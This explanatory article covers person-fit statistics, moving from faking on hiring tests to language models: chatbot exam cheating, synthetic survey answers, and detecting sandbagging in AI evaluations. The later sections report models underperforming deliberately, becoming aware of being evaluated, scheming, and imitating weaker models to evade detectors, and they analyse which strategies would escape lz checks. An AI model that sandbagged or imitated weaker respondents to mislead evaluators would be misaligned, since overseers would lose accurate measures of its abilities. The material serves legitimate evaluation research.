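Some researchers who study person fit outside the laboratory use two-level logistic regression, which predicts each answer from the item's location and estimates a separate slope for each person. A nearly flat slope indicates misfit, as in a person response curve. Other variables can then help explain why some slopes are flatter. Woods, Oltmanns and Turkheimer (2008) applied this method in *Detection of aberrant responding on a personality scale in a military sample*. Kleinbub and Seitz cite a 2009 study by LaHuis and Copeland as an example of using person fit to detect faking.

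A flat slope alone cannot show that an applicant faked, because careless answering also produces one. But if applicants had flatter slopes than comparable incumbents, faking would be a plausible cause, particularly if the misfit came from the statements most relevant to the job. Day (2008), in *Item and Person Characteristics as Predictors of Faking*, similarly expects applicants to fake more on some items than on others, an unevenness that person-fit statistics depend on to detect faking.

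Real applicants may not fake unevenly enough to be detected. *Differential Functioning by High and Low Impression Management Groups* compared applicants with high and low scores on impression management. On 35 of 55 personality items, the two groups answered differently even at the same estimated trait level. The high group was always more likely to give the flattering answer, so removing the affected items could not correct the scores. The extraversion items showed no such difference, so the faking, if it was faking, was not completely uniform. The groups were based on impression-management scores rather than known faking, and some people in the high group may have had the virtues they claimed.

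### How to find out whether a class is faking

The most direct way to check the classes would be to retest the same applicants when nothing depends on their answers. If the classes are correct, people in the traits-only class should score about the same as before, while people in the faking classes should score lower on desirable traits.

The retest would also need a comparison group tested twice under low stakes, because high scorers tend to score lower the second time even if they never faked. The scales in the German data had reliabilities of about 0.66 to 0.79. With a reliability of 0.75, people selected for scoring one standard deviation above the mean would on average score only 0.75 standard deviations above it on a retest. This drop of a quarter of a standard deviation, without any faking, is half the smallest average effect of faking in the meta-analysis that Seitz cites.

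Similar designs exist for other measures of faking. *Impression Management across Applicant and Incumbent Contexts* (2012) examined people who had taken personality tests twice, as applicants or incumbents, to see whether social desirability scales could detect those whose scores rose. Anglim (2017) compared applicants with non-applicants to test a continuous measure of desirable responding. The study used a follow-up questionnaire for some of them to check that the job application had caused the difference, and separate data from people instructed to fake to check what the measure represented. Researchers could use the same combination to test a faking class.

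Think-aloud studies could show whether the classes match what people were thinking. The original study by Robie and others provided the idea for the three strategies, but it does not show that a model assigns the right people to them. To test that, researchers would have to record what people say while they answer, classify the recordings without seeing the model's results, and compare their classifications with the model's. Speaking aloud slows people down, so this would not test the response-time part of the model. Three classes may also be too few, since Seitz and Ulitzsch mention a related study that identified 35 faking behaviours.

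Job performance is the outcome employers care about most, but it is harder to interpret. Seitz and colleagues suggest testing whether membership in the faking-only class predicts absenteeism or leaving the job early. Yet people in that class had lower integrity and intelligence scores, so they might do worse at work even if they had not faked. Good performance would not prove that they had answered honestly either. Seitz describes researchers who regard faking as a social skill, because they think people who manage their impression well on a questionnaire will also do so at work.

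A more informative test would use the trait scores that the model has corrected for faking. Seitz and Ulitzsch recommend checking whether the corrected scores agree more closely than the uncorrected ones with personality measures that resist faking, and whether they predict job performance better. If they do neither, the model may be removing real differences between applicants along with the faking.

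## Fit statistics applied to language models' answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the same tests and questionnaires as people. Some researchers calculate fit statistics for the models' answers to catch students who let a chatbot take an exam for them. Others do so to learn whether generated answers can replace those of survey respondents, or whether a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures the ability it seems to measure.

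Applying a fit statistic to a language model's answers requires choosing a reference group. The statistic tests whether the model answers like the group used to estimate the item difficulties, which can be people or other language models. A model that always gives its best answer can fit one group and not the other.

### Chatbots among students

Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, gave two multiple-choice tests to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken. The other had 20 quantitative items from a university entrance exam, with answers from over 4,800 examinees. They ran each chatbot 20 times and mixed its answers with those of students, so that 5% of the response sets were the chatbot's. They then calculated G, Gnormed,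 U3 and a version of U3 converted to a z-score.

All three chatbots had significantly higher values than the students on every statistic for both tests. The reported test results imply an AUC of about 0.94 to nearly 1 for chemistry and about 0.79 to 0.89 for the entrance exam. If the statistics followed normal curves with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off that flags 5% of students would catch at least 70% of the chatbot runs in chemistry but only about 30% to 55% on the entrance exam.

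Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for the items responsible. An item shows differential functioning if it is harder for one group than for another at the same overall ability. They gave the chemistry test to the three chatbots above and a newer version of each, six in all. Of the 22 items, 4 favoured the chatbots and 6 favoured the students. The table gives the share of right answers on some of them.

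| Item | What it requires | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Interpreting diagrams of particles | 97% | 67% |
| 6 | Interpreting diagrams of particles | 92% | 48% |
| 14 | Calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | Comparing gas volumes measured under the same conditions | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
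| 19 | Assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |

A chatbot that fails item 6 but passes item 19, which students found harder, makes a Guttman error even if it answered both as well as it could. To check for false positives, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots. Their preferred method flagged no items on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry items in more than 10% of the runs. All three were poor at separating strong students from weak ones, and one was among the six that had seemed to favour students.

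Detecting a real cheat would be harder. A student may ask a chatbot about only a few items, and the mix of the student's and the chatbot's answers could look less unusual than a chatbot's complete set. Better chatbots are also harder to detect, because a perfect score has no pattern of right and wrong answers to judge, and a nearly perfect score has very little. Strugatski and Alexandron point out that the method also weakens as cheating spreads, because the chatbots' answers then help to define what is normal.

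### Survey answers that are too regular

Generated answers are a problem in surveys too. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a crowdsourcing platform reported using language models to answer open-ended questions. The paper introduces a data set for studying detection and finds that AI use is visible in single answers and in behavioural patterns across all of a respondent's answers.

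Language models' answers to rating scales may be too orderly. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) estimated item parameters from the answers of 6,245 Korean adults who had rated their own digital skills. The survey had seven items about computers and seven about mobile devices, each with four options from "not at all" to "very much". Song and Hong then invented 1,300 people whose mix of age, education, region and sex matched the population's, described each one to the language model gpt-oss-120b, and asked it to answer as that person.

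Using the human parameters, Song and Hong found that 12 of the 14 items had infits between 0.45 and 0.68 in the generated data, while no item had an infit below 0.80 in the human data. The other two items, which asked about scanning for malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78 in the generated data. An analyst who looked only for irregular answers would have noticed those two items and missed the other 12.

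Checks on individual respondents have the same weakness. If someone answers "somewhat" to all seven mobile items, the infit with Song and Hong's parameters is about 0.14, because every answer is close to what the Rasch model predicts for that total score. A rule that flags infit above 1.5, or lz below −1.645, would not flag this pattern.

Flagging low infit would not solve the problem, because many people's answers are also very regular. Flagging every record with an infit below 0.70 would catch 43% of generated records on the computer scale but also flag 38% of human ones. On the mobile scale, the figures were 53% and 37%. If 30% of records were generated, only 33% of the flags on the computer scale and 38% on the mobile scale would be correct, compared with 30% if records were flagged at random.

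A short scale makes low infit common even when nobody answers aberrantly. By a rough calculation, about 40% of people who answer seven items exactly as the Rasch model assumes would have an infit below 0.70. The item figures are much more informative because each combines over 1,000 records. They can show that a whole batch of answers is unlike the human data, but not which records in a mixed batch a language model wrote. Song and Hong say that low infit is not a detector of synthetic data.

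The answers are probably this regular because the language model hardly varies them once it has a description of the person. When Song and Hong generated answers for 200 of the invented people three times, each person's score varied only about a third as much as the human-based model predicts. The language model also chose "not at all" for only about 0.2% of the computer items, compared with 21.5% among people. Even when the description said that the person had not used the internet in the past month, it mostly answered "not really", whereas people in that position mostly answered "not at all".

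This is unlikely to be a quirk of one language model. According to Song and Hong, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) audited 37 models on three questionnaires and also found overly consistent answers with too little variation. Neither instructions to avoid bias nor example answers removed the problem. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* reports that language models' answers to a questionnaire about exercise varied less than people's. Giving the models interviews with the people they were imitating made some models' answers more varied.

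Infit depends on the reference group here too. When Song and Hong estimated the item parameters from the generated answers instead, the low infit disappeared. The Rasch model fit the regular answers by spreading the item difficulties further apart, which put malware scanning 5.6 and 8.7 logits above the average item on the two scales. An analyst with only generated data could easily conclude that the answers fit well.

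### Weak language models on medical questions

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, used language models as the reference group. They gave 71 models 1,100 multiple-choice questions from three public medical benchmarks, 100 on each of 11 topics. They kept the 645 questions that seemed to measure the same ability as the others on their topic, and fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each topic.

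Luo and colleagues used the person-fit statistic Zh, which is normally another name for lz, and treated values below −1.96 as misfit. If Zh followed a standard normal curve, about 20 of the 781 combinations of model and topic would fall below this cut-off by chance. They plot the misfitting combinations but don't count them, so it is unclear how many more than 20 there were.

Misfit occurred at all levels of ability, but very low values of Zh were more common where ability was below −1. In this group, most combinations with at least three right answers on very hard questions (those that fewer than 20% of the language models answered correctly) fell below the cut-off. An appendix to the article attributes the misfit to "format brittleness", or success that depends on superficial features of a question, while the main text leaves the cause open. The link with hard questions cannot show what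 caused the misfit, because a weak model's success on a very hard question lowers Zh by definition, whatever the reason for that success.

Guessing could produce this pattern, because the two-parameter model does not account for it. A weak language model that guesses among four options on ten very hard questions has a 47% chance of getting at least three right, even if the two-parameter model puts that chance near zero. Guessing may even work better than knowledge on such questions, because questions that most models get wrong often have a tempting wrong option.

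Some of the misfit may also come from unusable answers. Luo and colleagues required a single letter and counted answers in any other format as failures. The weakest language model, a version of CodeLlama, passed 9.6% of the easy questions and 13.7% of the medium ones. Guessing among four options would have given about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

The measurement model may also be wrong for weak language models. Only 5 of the 71 language models had an average ability below −1, so there was little data on how weak ones answer.

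Luo and colleagues also looked for language models that did better on harder questions than on easier ones. OpenAI's codex-mini, which ranked third, passed 88.5% of the extremely easy questions and 98.1% of the easy ones. But this can happen even when the two-parameter model holds exactly. A language model with an ability of 2 has a 90% chance of passing a question with difficulty −3.5 and discrimination 0.4, and a 99.8% chance of passing a harder one with difficulty −1 and discrimination 2. Some of the other reversals they found are half a percentage point or less and could easily be due to chance.

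None of these findings is good evidence of misconduct. Guessing, invalid answers and a poorly fitting measurement model can explain the misfit among weak language models. To separate these explanations, researchers could fit a model that allows for guessing, analyse invalid answers separately, and repeat the questions with the options in a different order.

### Counting related models as independent

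Twenty runs of the same chatbot are not equivalent to twenty students. Suppose a chatbot gives identical answers in all 20 runs and has a higher G than 90% of students. A test that treats the runs as independent would give a p-value of about one in a billion, although one student in ten has a G at least as high. In practice the runs differ a little, but additional runs mainly make the estimate for that chatbot more precise. They provide little evidence about whether another chatbot will misfit.

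Different language models can also be closely related, because developers often adapt an existing model or train several on similar data. The 71 models in the medical study include eight from Meta and eight from Mistral, along with models that other developers built from theirs. GLM 4 32B is listed under two vendors, with almost the same estimated ability (0.419 and 0.413).

A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much information this can cost. If n respondents come in groups of m, and the correlation between members of a group is ρ, the effective number of respondents is

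n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If language models fall into groups of eight with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 71 models provide roughly as much information about a question's difficulty as 16 independent models would. The estimated difficulties are then much less certain than they appear.

Related models can also distort which models look aberrant. If eight related models share an unusual weakness, their wrong answers raise the estimated difficulty of the affected questions, which hides their own misfit. An unrelated model that answers those questions correctly may then look aberrant. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving each model family the same total weight, or by estimating the difficulties without the family they are testing.

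Similarities between related language models can also affect checks of how well the measurement model predicts new answers. Luo and colleagues estimated the question parameters from 57 language models and predicted the other 14 models' answers with 83.3% accuracy. If some of the 14 were related to any of the 57, accuracy could be lower for a model from a new family.

### The same questions in another language

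A person-fit test assumes that each item has the same difficulty for everyone in the group tested. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested this assumption with translated benchmarks. It used 102 language models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions in 7 languages from Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

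For each language, the items with the most stable difficulty ranks anchored the scale to the English one, which removed the effect of a language being harder overall. On average, 48.3% of the remaining mathematics items and 31.8% of the remaining knowledge items still differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. The mean shifts were 1.14 logits for mathematics and 1.50 for knowledge. Swahili had the highest share of shifted knowledge items, at 69%.

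An equal shift in difficulty on every item would cause no misfit, just as uniform faking causes none, but uneven shifts do. A respondent two logits above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering it correctly, but if translation makes the item 1.5 logits harder, the chance falls to 62%. A fit test that uses the English difficulty will then count a fairly common wrong answer as unlikely.

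These surprises add up on a long test. Suppose a 250-item test has the same spread of difficulties as the eight-item test that Anna, Ben and Carla took, and translation shifts half of its items by 1.14 logits, making as many harder as easier at each difficulty level. An honest respondent with a known trait level of 0 would fall below −1.645 on lz about 26% of the time, instead of 5%. On a 40-item test with similar shifts, the rate would be about 11%. Adding items normally improves detection, but here it mostly increases false alarms.

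The same shifts could mislead an analyst who uses a mixture model. Rost's model, fitted to pooled English and Swahili answers, might produce two classes with different item difficulties. These classes would represent the two languages, not honest and dishonest answering. Estimating difficulties separately for each language, or dropping the items that shift, would solve this problem.

Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The shifts may be smaller for models that handle all the languages well. Still, anyone who wants to use item difficulties estimated in English for another language should check them first.

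### Memorized questions and flattering answers

Language models may have seen benchmark questions during training, which Zeinfeld and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the newer chatbots' very high scores. Memorization affects answer patterns in the same way as advance knowledge of exam questions. If a weak model has memorized a few hard questions, its correct answers to them will look improbable, but a model that has memorized nearly all the questions will look able.

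Comparing a language model's answers to published and new questions is more promising than calculating lz for the whole test. The approximation for partial faking applies, with the published questions as the fakeable items. Suppose there are 50 published and 50 new questions with the same spread of difficulties as the eight-item test, and memorization makes the published ones one logit easier. A comparison with a 5% false-positive rate would detect this about 66% of the time for a language model of average ability. The difficulties would have to be estimated from the answers of people or language models that had not seen any of the questions, so that memorization did not distort them too.

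Language models can also show social desirability bias, giving answers that make them look good. Song and Hong cite a 2024 study by Salecha and others that found a human-like form of this bias in models' answers to personality questionnaires. But the bias would cause no misfit if it shifted all the answers evenly.

High scores on a desirable scale can have causes other than faking. The generated answers in Song and Hong's study were 2.4 logits above the human average for computer skills. The language model was answering for invented people and hardly ever used the lowest option, so the high scores are better explained by a poor imitation of people with few skills than by exaggeration. A mixture model with only "honest" and "faking" classes might well put these records in the faking class.

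## Whether pattern checks can detect a strategic AI system

Evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities and for good conduct. A system that answers strategically could make either kind of score misleading.

*Strategic underperformance*, or sandbagging, means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and safety refusals because a sandbagging system has the ability and suppresses it only in some contexts. Developers can induce sandbagging to give researchers known cases to study, for example by training a model to show a skill only after it receives a password. It can also emerge from what a model has learned, without anyone intending it.

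*Strategic self-presentation* is the counterpart of faking good. The system answers in a way that makes it look safer or more honest than it is outside the test.

### Evidence that models answer strategically

Language models can underperform when asked to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and then asked the models to get particular scores. Several closed models underperformed markedly, and models that were good at reasoning and following instructions were more likely to underperform.

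Hitting a requested score is harder. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 250 four-option reasoning questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each model to perform at a given percentage of its ability.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 97% right | 98% right |
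| 80% | 98% | 97% |
| 60% | 98% | 92% |
| 40% | 22% | 13% |
| 30% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | No result |

Someone who knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test, so a score of 1% requires knowing the right answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) takes this reasoning from symptom validity tests, which neuropsychologists use to detect feigned impairment. The check did not help with the small language models in that study because, when told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. It also misses any system that keeps its score at or above chance.

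All these models were following an instruction, so the results show what they can do but not what they are inclined to do. A 2024 study by Alexander Meinke and others, which Cacioli cites, provides some evidence of inclination. It found that some of the most capable models schemed spontaneously, including by strategically underperforming.

A system that cannot tell a test from ordinary use has little opportunity to behave differently on the test. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers altered the context to make the models more aware of being evaluated. The exception was programming tasks, where models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code. Because the researchers heightened the awareness artificially, the experiment does not show how often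 models recognise an ordinary test.

### Two ways to score 4 out of 8

Suppose a system could pass all eight items on the test that Anna, Ben and Carla took, but aims for a score of 4.

The system could randomly choose four of the eight items to fail. There are 70 equally likely ways to do this. On this test, a pattern with a score of 4 has an lz below −1.645 if the difficulties of the passed items add up to −0.5 or more. The sum is −3 for Ben and 1 for Carla. Of the 70 patterns, 45 have a sum of −0.5 or more, so lz would flag the system 64% of the time.

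The system could instead imitate an honest respondent with a trait level of 0, producing each response pattern as often as those respondents do when they score 4. It would then fail the hardest item much more often than the easiest. The proof about uniform faking implies that lz would flag the system exactly as often as it flags honest respondents with that score, 5.5% of the time.

Many systems would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a system ranks the items correctly by difficulty but estimates the gaps between them at half their true size. It then imitates how an honest respondent would answer if those estimates were correct. The table shows how often lz would flag each strategy on the eight-item test and on a 40-item test with five items at each difficulty. The 40-item figures use a normal approximation.

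| How the system chooses its failures | 8 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 64% | 99% |
| Like an honest respondent, but underestimating the spread of difficulty by half | 25% | 62% |
| Like an honest respondent | 5.5% | 5% |

A longer test is more likely to expose a system that imitates a weaker respondent poorly, but it doesn't help if the imitation is perfect. Detection therefore depends on how well the system can predict which items a weaker respondent would fail.

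### How well models predict difficulty

Asking language models directly how hard a question is gives fairly poor predictions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on questions from four exams that students had taken. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and the real difficulties averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.41 for mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The ratings also tended to be too low and too close together, which is the error in the middle row of the table above.

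Newer models do not seem to have solved this. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 predicted the difficulty of reading and writing questions best, with a moderate weighted kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.578. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) concludes that the correlations are too weak for LLM predictions to replace trials with real examinees.

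Models can also be poor at imitating weak students. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a low-proficiency student, the models' accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. In *HACHIMI-II* (2026), ordinary simulations of the weakest third of students on one exam got 78% to 83% of answers right, while the students themselves got 22%.

Other results suggest that a system could do better. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found correlations near zero for direct estimates of difficulty. But the researchers then had models answer 631 American school mathematics questions as pupils of four skill levels, in simulated classes of 300. When they combined the three best models, the share of simulated pupils who passed each question correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with the real share, depending on the grade. Training may also help. The simulator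 introduced in *HACHIMI-II* followed the real level of each group of students and matched the real student's result on 61% to 75% of individual answers.

Li and colleagues' finding about weak students may already be out of date. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner, its accuracy fell from 97% to 32%. Its answers were spread over all four letters, but this does not show that it mostly failed the harder questions, as an honest beginner would.

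The classroom simulations are also less of a threat to pattern checks than their correlations suggest. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, the models that were better at mathematics were generally worse at simulating pupils, and a system hiding a strong ability would resemble those models. The simulated pupils' most popular wrong option also matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% by chance. A likelihood-ratio index that uses the specific option chosen might therefore detect an imitation that looks convincing when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

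On a test of AI abilities, the system would usually have to imitate a weaker language model, not a weaker student. Gan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the answers of a weaker one from the same family, Qwen3-1.7B. They then adjusted the effect of the training until the two models' overall scores were similar. The table shows the share of multiple-choice reasoning questions that each model got right.

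| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 95% | 62% | 89% |
| Trained to score lower | 78% | 80% | 41% | 75% |
| Genuinely weaker | 83% | 87% | 15% | 73% |

The trained model passed too many hard questions and failed too many easy ones. It passed about 24 of the roughly 57 hard questions, while the weaker model's rate would give about 9. A person-fit test would very probably flag a difference this large if honest models of that strength all resembled the weaker model, but one reference model is not enough to tell whether they do.

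The imitation was much better when the task was to call a software tool with the right arguments. On that task, the difficulty profile and the kinds of error came close to the weaker model's. Gan and colleagues observed this in only one model family, but the result shows that a fairly ordinary training method can sometimes lower a model's score believably.

Answer letters provide another clue. When Gan and colleagues pushed the reasoning score very low, up to 97% of the new errors landed on one letter, whereas no ordinary model in their pool chose any letter more than 30% of the time. But Cacioli points out in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of letters. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one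 team train models to underperform and another team try to find them. Gan and colleagues cite it as evidence that imitation can evade detectors that use only a model's answers.

### A direct test of person fit

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied lz to language models that had changed their behaviour when instructed to. They estimated item parameters from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They tested detection on 196 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. A hidden instruction told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible.

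Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the instructed behavior sandbagging, but it is closer to faking good because it made the models look safer. They set the cut-off at −0.87 because 10% of 171 models without the instruction fell at or below that value.

| When the model became more cautious | Runs | Flagged by lz |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 31 | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 30 | 97% |
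| On every request | 31 | 35% |

As the theory predicts, lz detected selective changes much better than uniform ones, even though the uniform changes were far larger (a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.24 to 0.35). The 35% detection rate for uniform changes is still above the false-positive rate of 10%, which suggests that the extra caution did not shift every answer equally. Most of these detections came from a version of the instruction that gave the model an incentive, where lz flagged 7 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 21 for the other two versions.

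Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for uniform changes by comparing each model's estimated trait level on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and combining it with lz flagged 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. The study does not include a false-positive rate for the combination, but it must be at least 10%, the rate at which lz alone flags unmanipulated models. If 5 of 100 models answered selectively, lz would flag nearly all of them and 9 or 10 others, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

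These results are good, but the strategies were crude. The models had received a simple instruction and no training in avoiding detection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to catch than ones that scheme. Language models may also have been trained on texts about person-fit statistics, whereas the coached fakers in the Army experiment learned only which answers look good.

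### Which conditions hold for AI systems

*Undistorted items.* Person fit needs some items that the system does not distort. A system that wants to underperform can fail any question it is able to pass, so there will be undistorted items only if it chooses to leave some alone. For example, it might hide what it knows about dangerous biology but answer general science questions normally. With 50 questions of each kind, spread in difficulty like the eight-item test, the approximation for partial faking suggests that comparing the two sets would detect a drop of two logits about 98% of the time.

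Explaining the drop would be harder. The developer may have kept dangerous material out of the training data, in which case the system really is weak in that area. Honest systems can also perform unevenly. Luo and colleagues found striking differences in the same language model's performance across medical topics.

Pattern checks need correct item parameters, and current estimates are rough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used the first half to find the 25 most discriminating items on a benchmark. When they re-estimated these items' discrimination from the second half, it was only 28% of the first estimate on one benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

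Gan and colleagues tested only six language models, each at two settings, so they used their estimates only to sort questions into easy, medium and hard. In a simulation with a similar number of respondents, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was about 0.93 for difficulty but only about 0.60 for discrimination. Capable models cause another problem, because a question that every model passes has no usable difficulty estimate. At least 90% of Li and colleagues' models solved about three quarters of the medical questions.

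The items should also measure a single trait. On the eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If an analyst pooled these benchmarks under one "safety" trait, an honest but strict model could look aberrant because it passed difficult items that test whether it refuses harmful requests and failed easy items that test whether it answers harmless ones. Separate analyses avoid this problem, whereas a joint model with several traits gave unstable estimates when Luo and colleagues tried it.

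Human examinees are a poor reference group for pattern checks on AI systems, because chatbots' answer patterns don't fit those of students even when the chatbots are doing their best. Weaker language models are a better reference group, and many of them will often score in the same range as an underperforming system. But these models must not be hiding abilities themselves, or the check could treat the resulting answer patterns as normal.

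Answers are easier to keep independent when testing AI systems than when testing people. Song and Hong put every question in a separate request, so that no answer could influence another. A system without memory between requests cannot count its failures to reach an exact score, but it can still imitate a weaker respondent by judging each question separately. On the eight-item test, its score would then average 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.2.

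Mixture models also need many respondents and a stable class whose members answer in similar ways, and neither is available at present. The hiring studies had thousands of applicants, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models, many of them related. If 5% of those models underperformed, the class would have about ten members, and the analyst would have to estimate the difficulties of hundreds of items from their answers.

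The ten might not resemble each other either. Gan and colleagues' training method made one model favour the letter D and two models from another family favour A, whereas Claude and Gemini avoided the right answers when told to score very low. An exploratory mixture fitted to the safety benchmarks would probably separate strict models from permissive ones before it found any strategic class. A confirmatory mixture has fewer parameters to estimate, but the analyst must know the strategy in advance.

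### Retesting in different contexts

Evaluators can retest an AI system in ways they can't retest a person. If the system keeps no memory between sessions, it can take the same test a hundred times without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers. Evaluators can also reword the questions, reorder them, or place them in contexts where a different answer would serve the system's interests.

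Repeating the test works well for detecting crude strategies. A system that fails four of the eight items at random each time would change its result on four items, on average, from one sitting to the next. Real models can be much more consistent. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated one benchmark, the median model's results differed on 2.8% of items, although the figure was 25% on another benchmark whose scoring is sensitive to small changes in an answer.

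A system that always fails the four hardest items is consistent, but suspiciously regular. On ten new tests with the same difficulties, it would produce Anna's perfect pattern every time. An honest respondent who scored 4 on each test would produce that pattern on all ten about once in 100,000 attempts at the set.

Repeated testing does not expose a system that imitates the same weaker respondent on every test, because the proof about uniform faking applies to a series of any length. A hundred tests would measure the imitated trait level very precisely but reveal nothing about the system's actual ability. Rewording or reordering the questions does not help if the system judges each question by its content and keeps to the same strategy.

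Changing the incentive is more promising because it may change the system's strategy. Evaluators could present the same questions once as a test on which a high score leads to restrictions, and once as ordinary work in which mistakes have serious consequences. If the system does much better in the second context, the higher score better reflects its ability, because it is unlikely to answer many hard questions correctly by luck. This reasoning doesn't apply to self-presentation. If a system is cautious in one context and permissive in the other, evaluators still have to work out which behavior is closer to how it acts in ordinary use.

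Comparing a system's estimated trait level in two contexts is a different test from person fit. Researchers make the same kind of comparison when they retest job applicants under honest instructions. Under the Rasch model, it requires only the two total scores. It can detect even a perfect imitation of a weaker respondent, provided the system drops the imitation in one context. With questions spread in difficulty like those in the eight-item test, about 290 in each context would be enough to detect a half-logit shift 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate. That would be a very long test for a person but a modest one for a language model.

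The comparison fails if the system recognises both contexts as tests and underperforms in both. An earlier score doesn't help either if the system was already underperforming then. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' experiment did not face this problem because its earlier estimates came from models that had not received the cautious instruction.

Evaluators also need to know how much the scores of honest systems change between the same two contexts, since a new prompt can affect performance for reasons unrelated to strategy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not base their cut-off on this variation, but on how well 40 items could tell different models apart. Evaluators also cannot assume that they are retesting the same system. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested one model through its provider after two months, its results differed on 33.6% of the items, compared with the 2.0% they expected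 from ordinary variation. The provider may have changed the model, and such a change could look like a new strategy if evaluators see only the answers.
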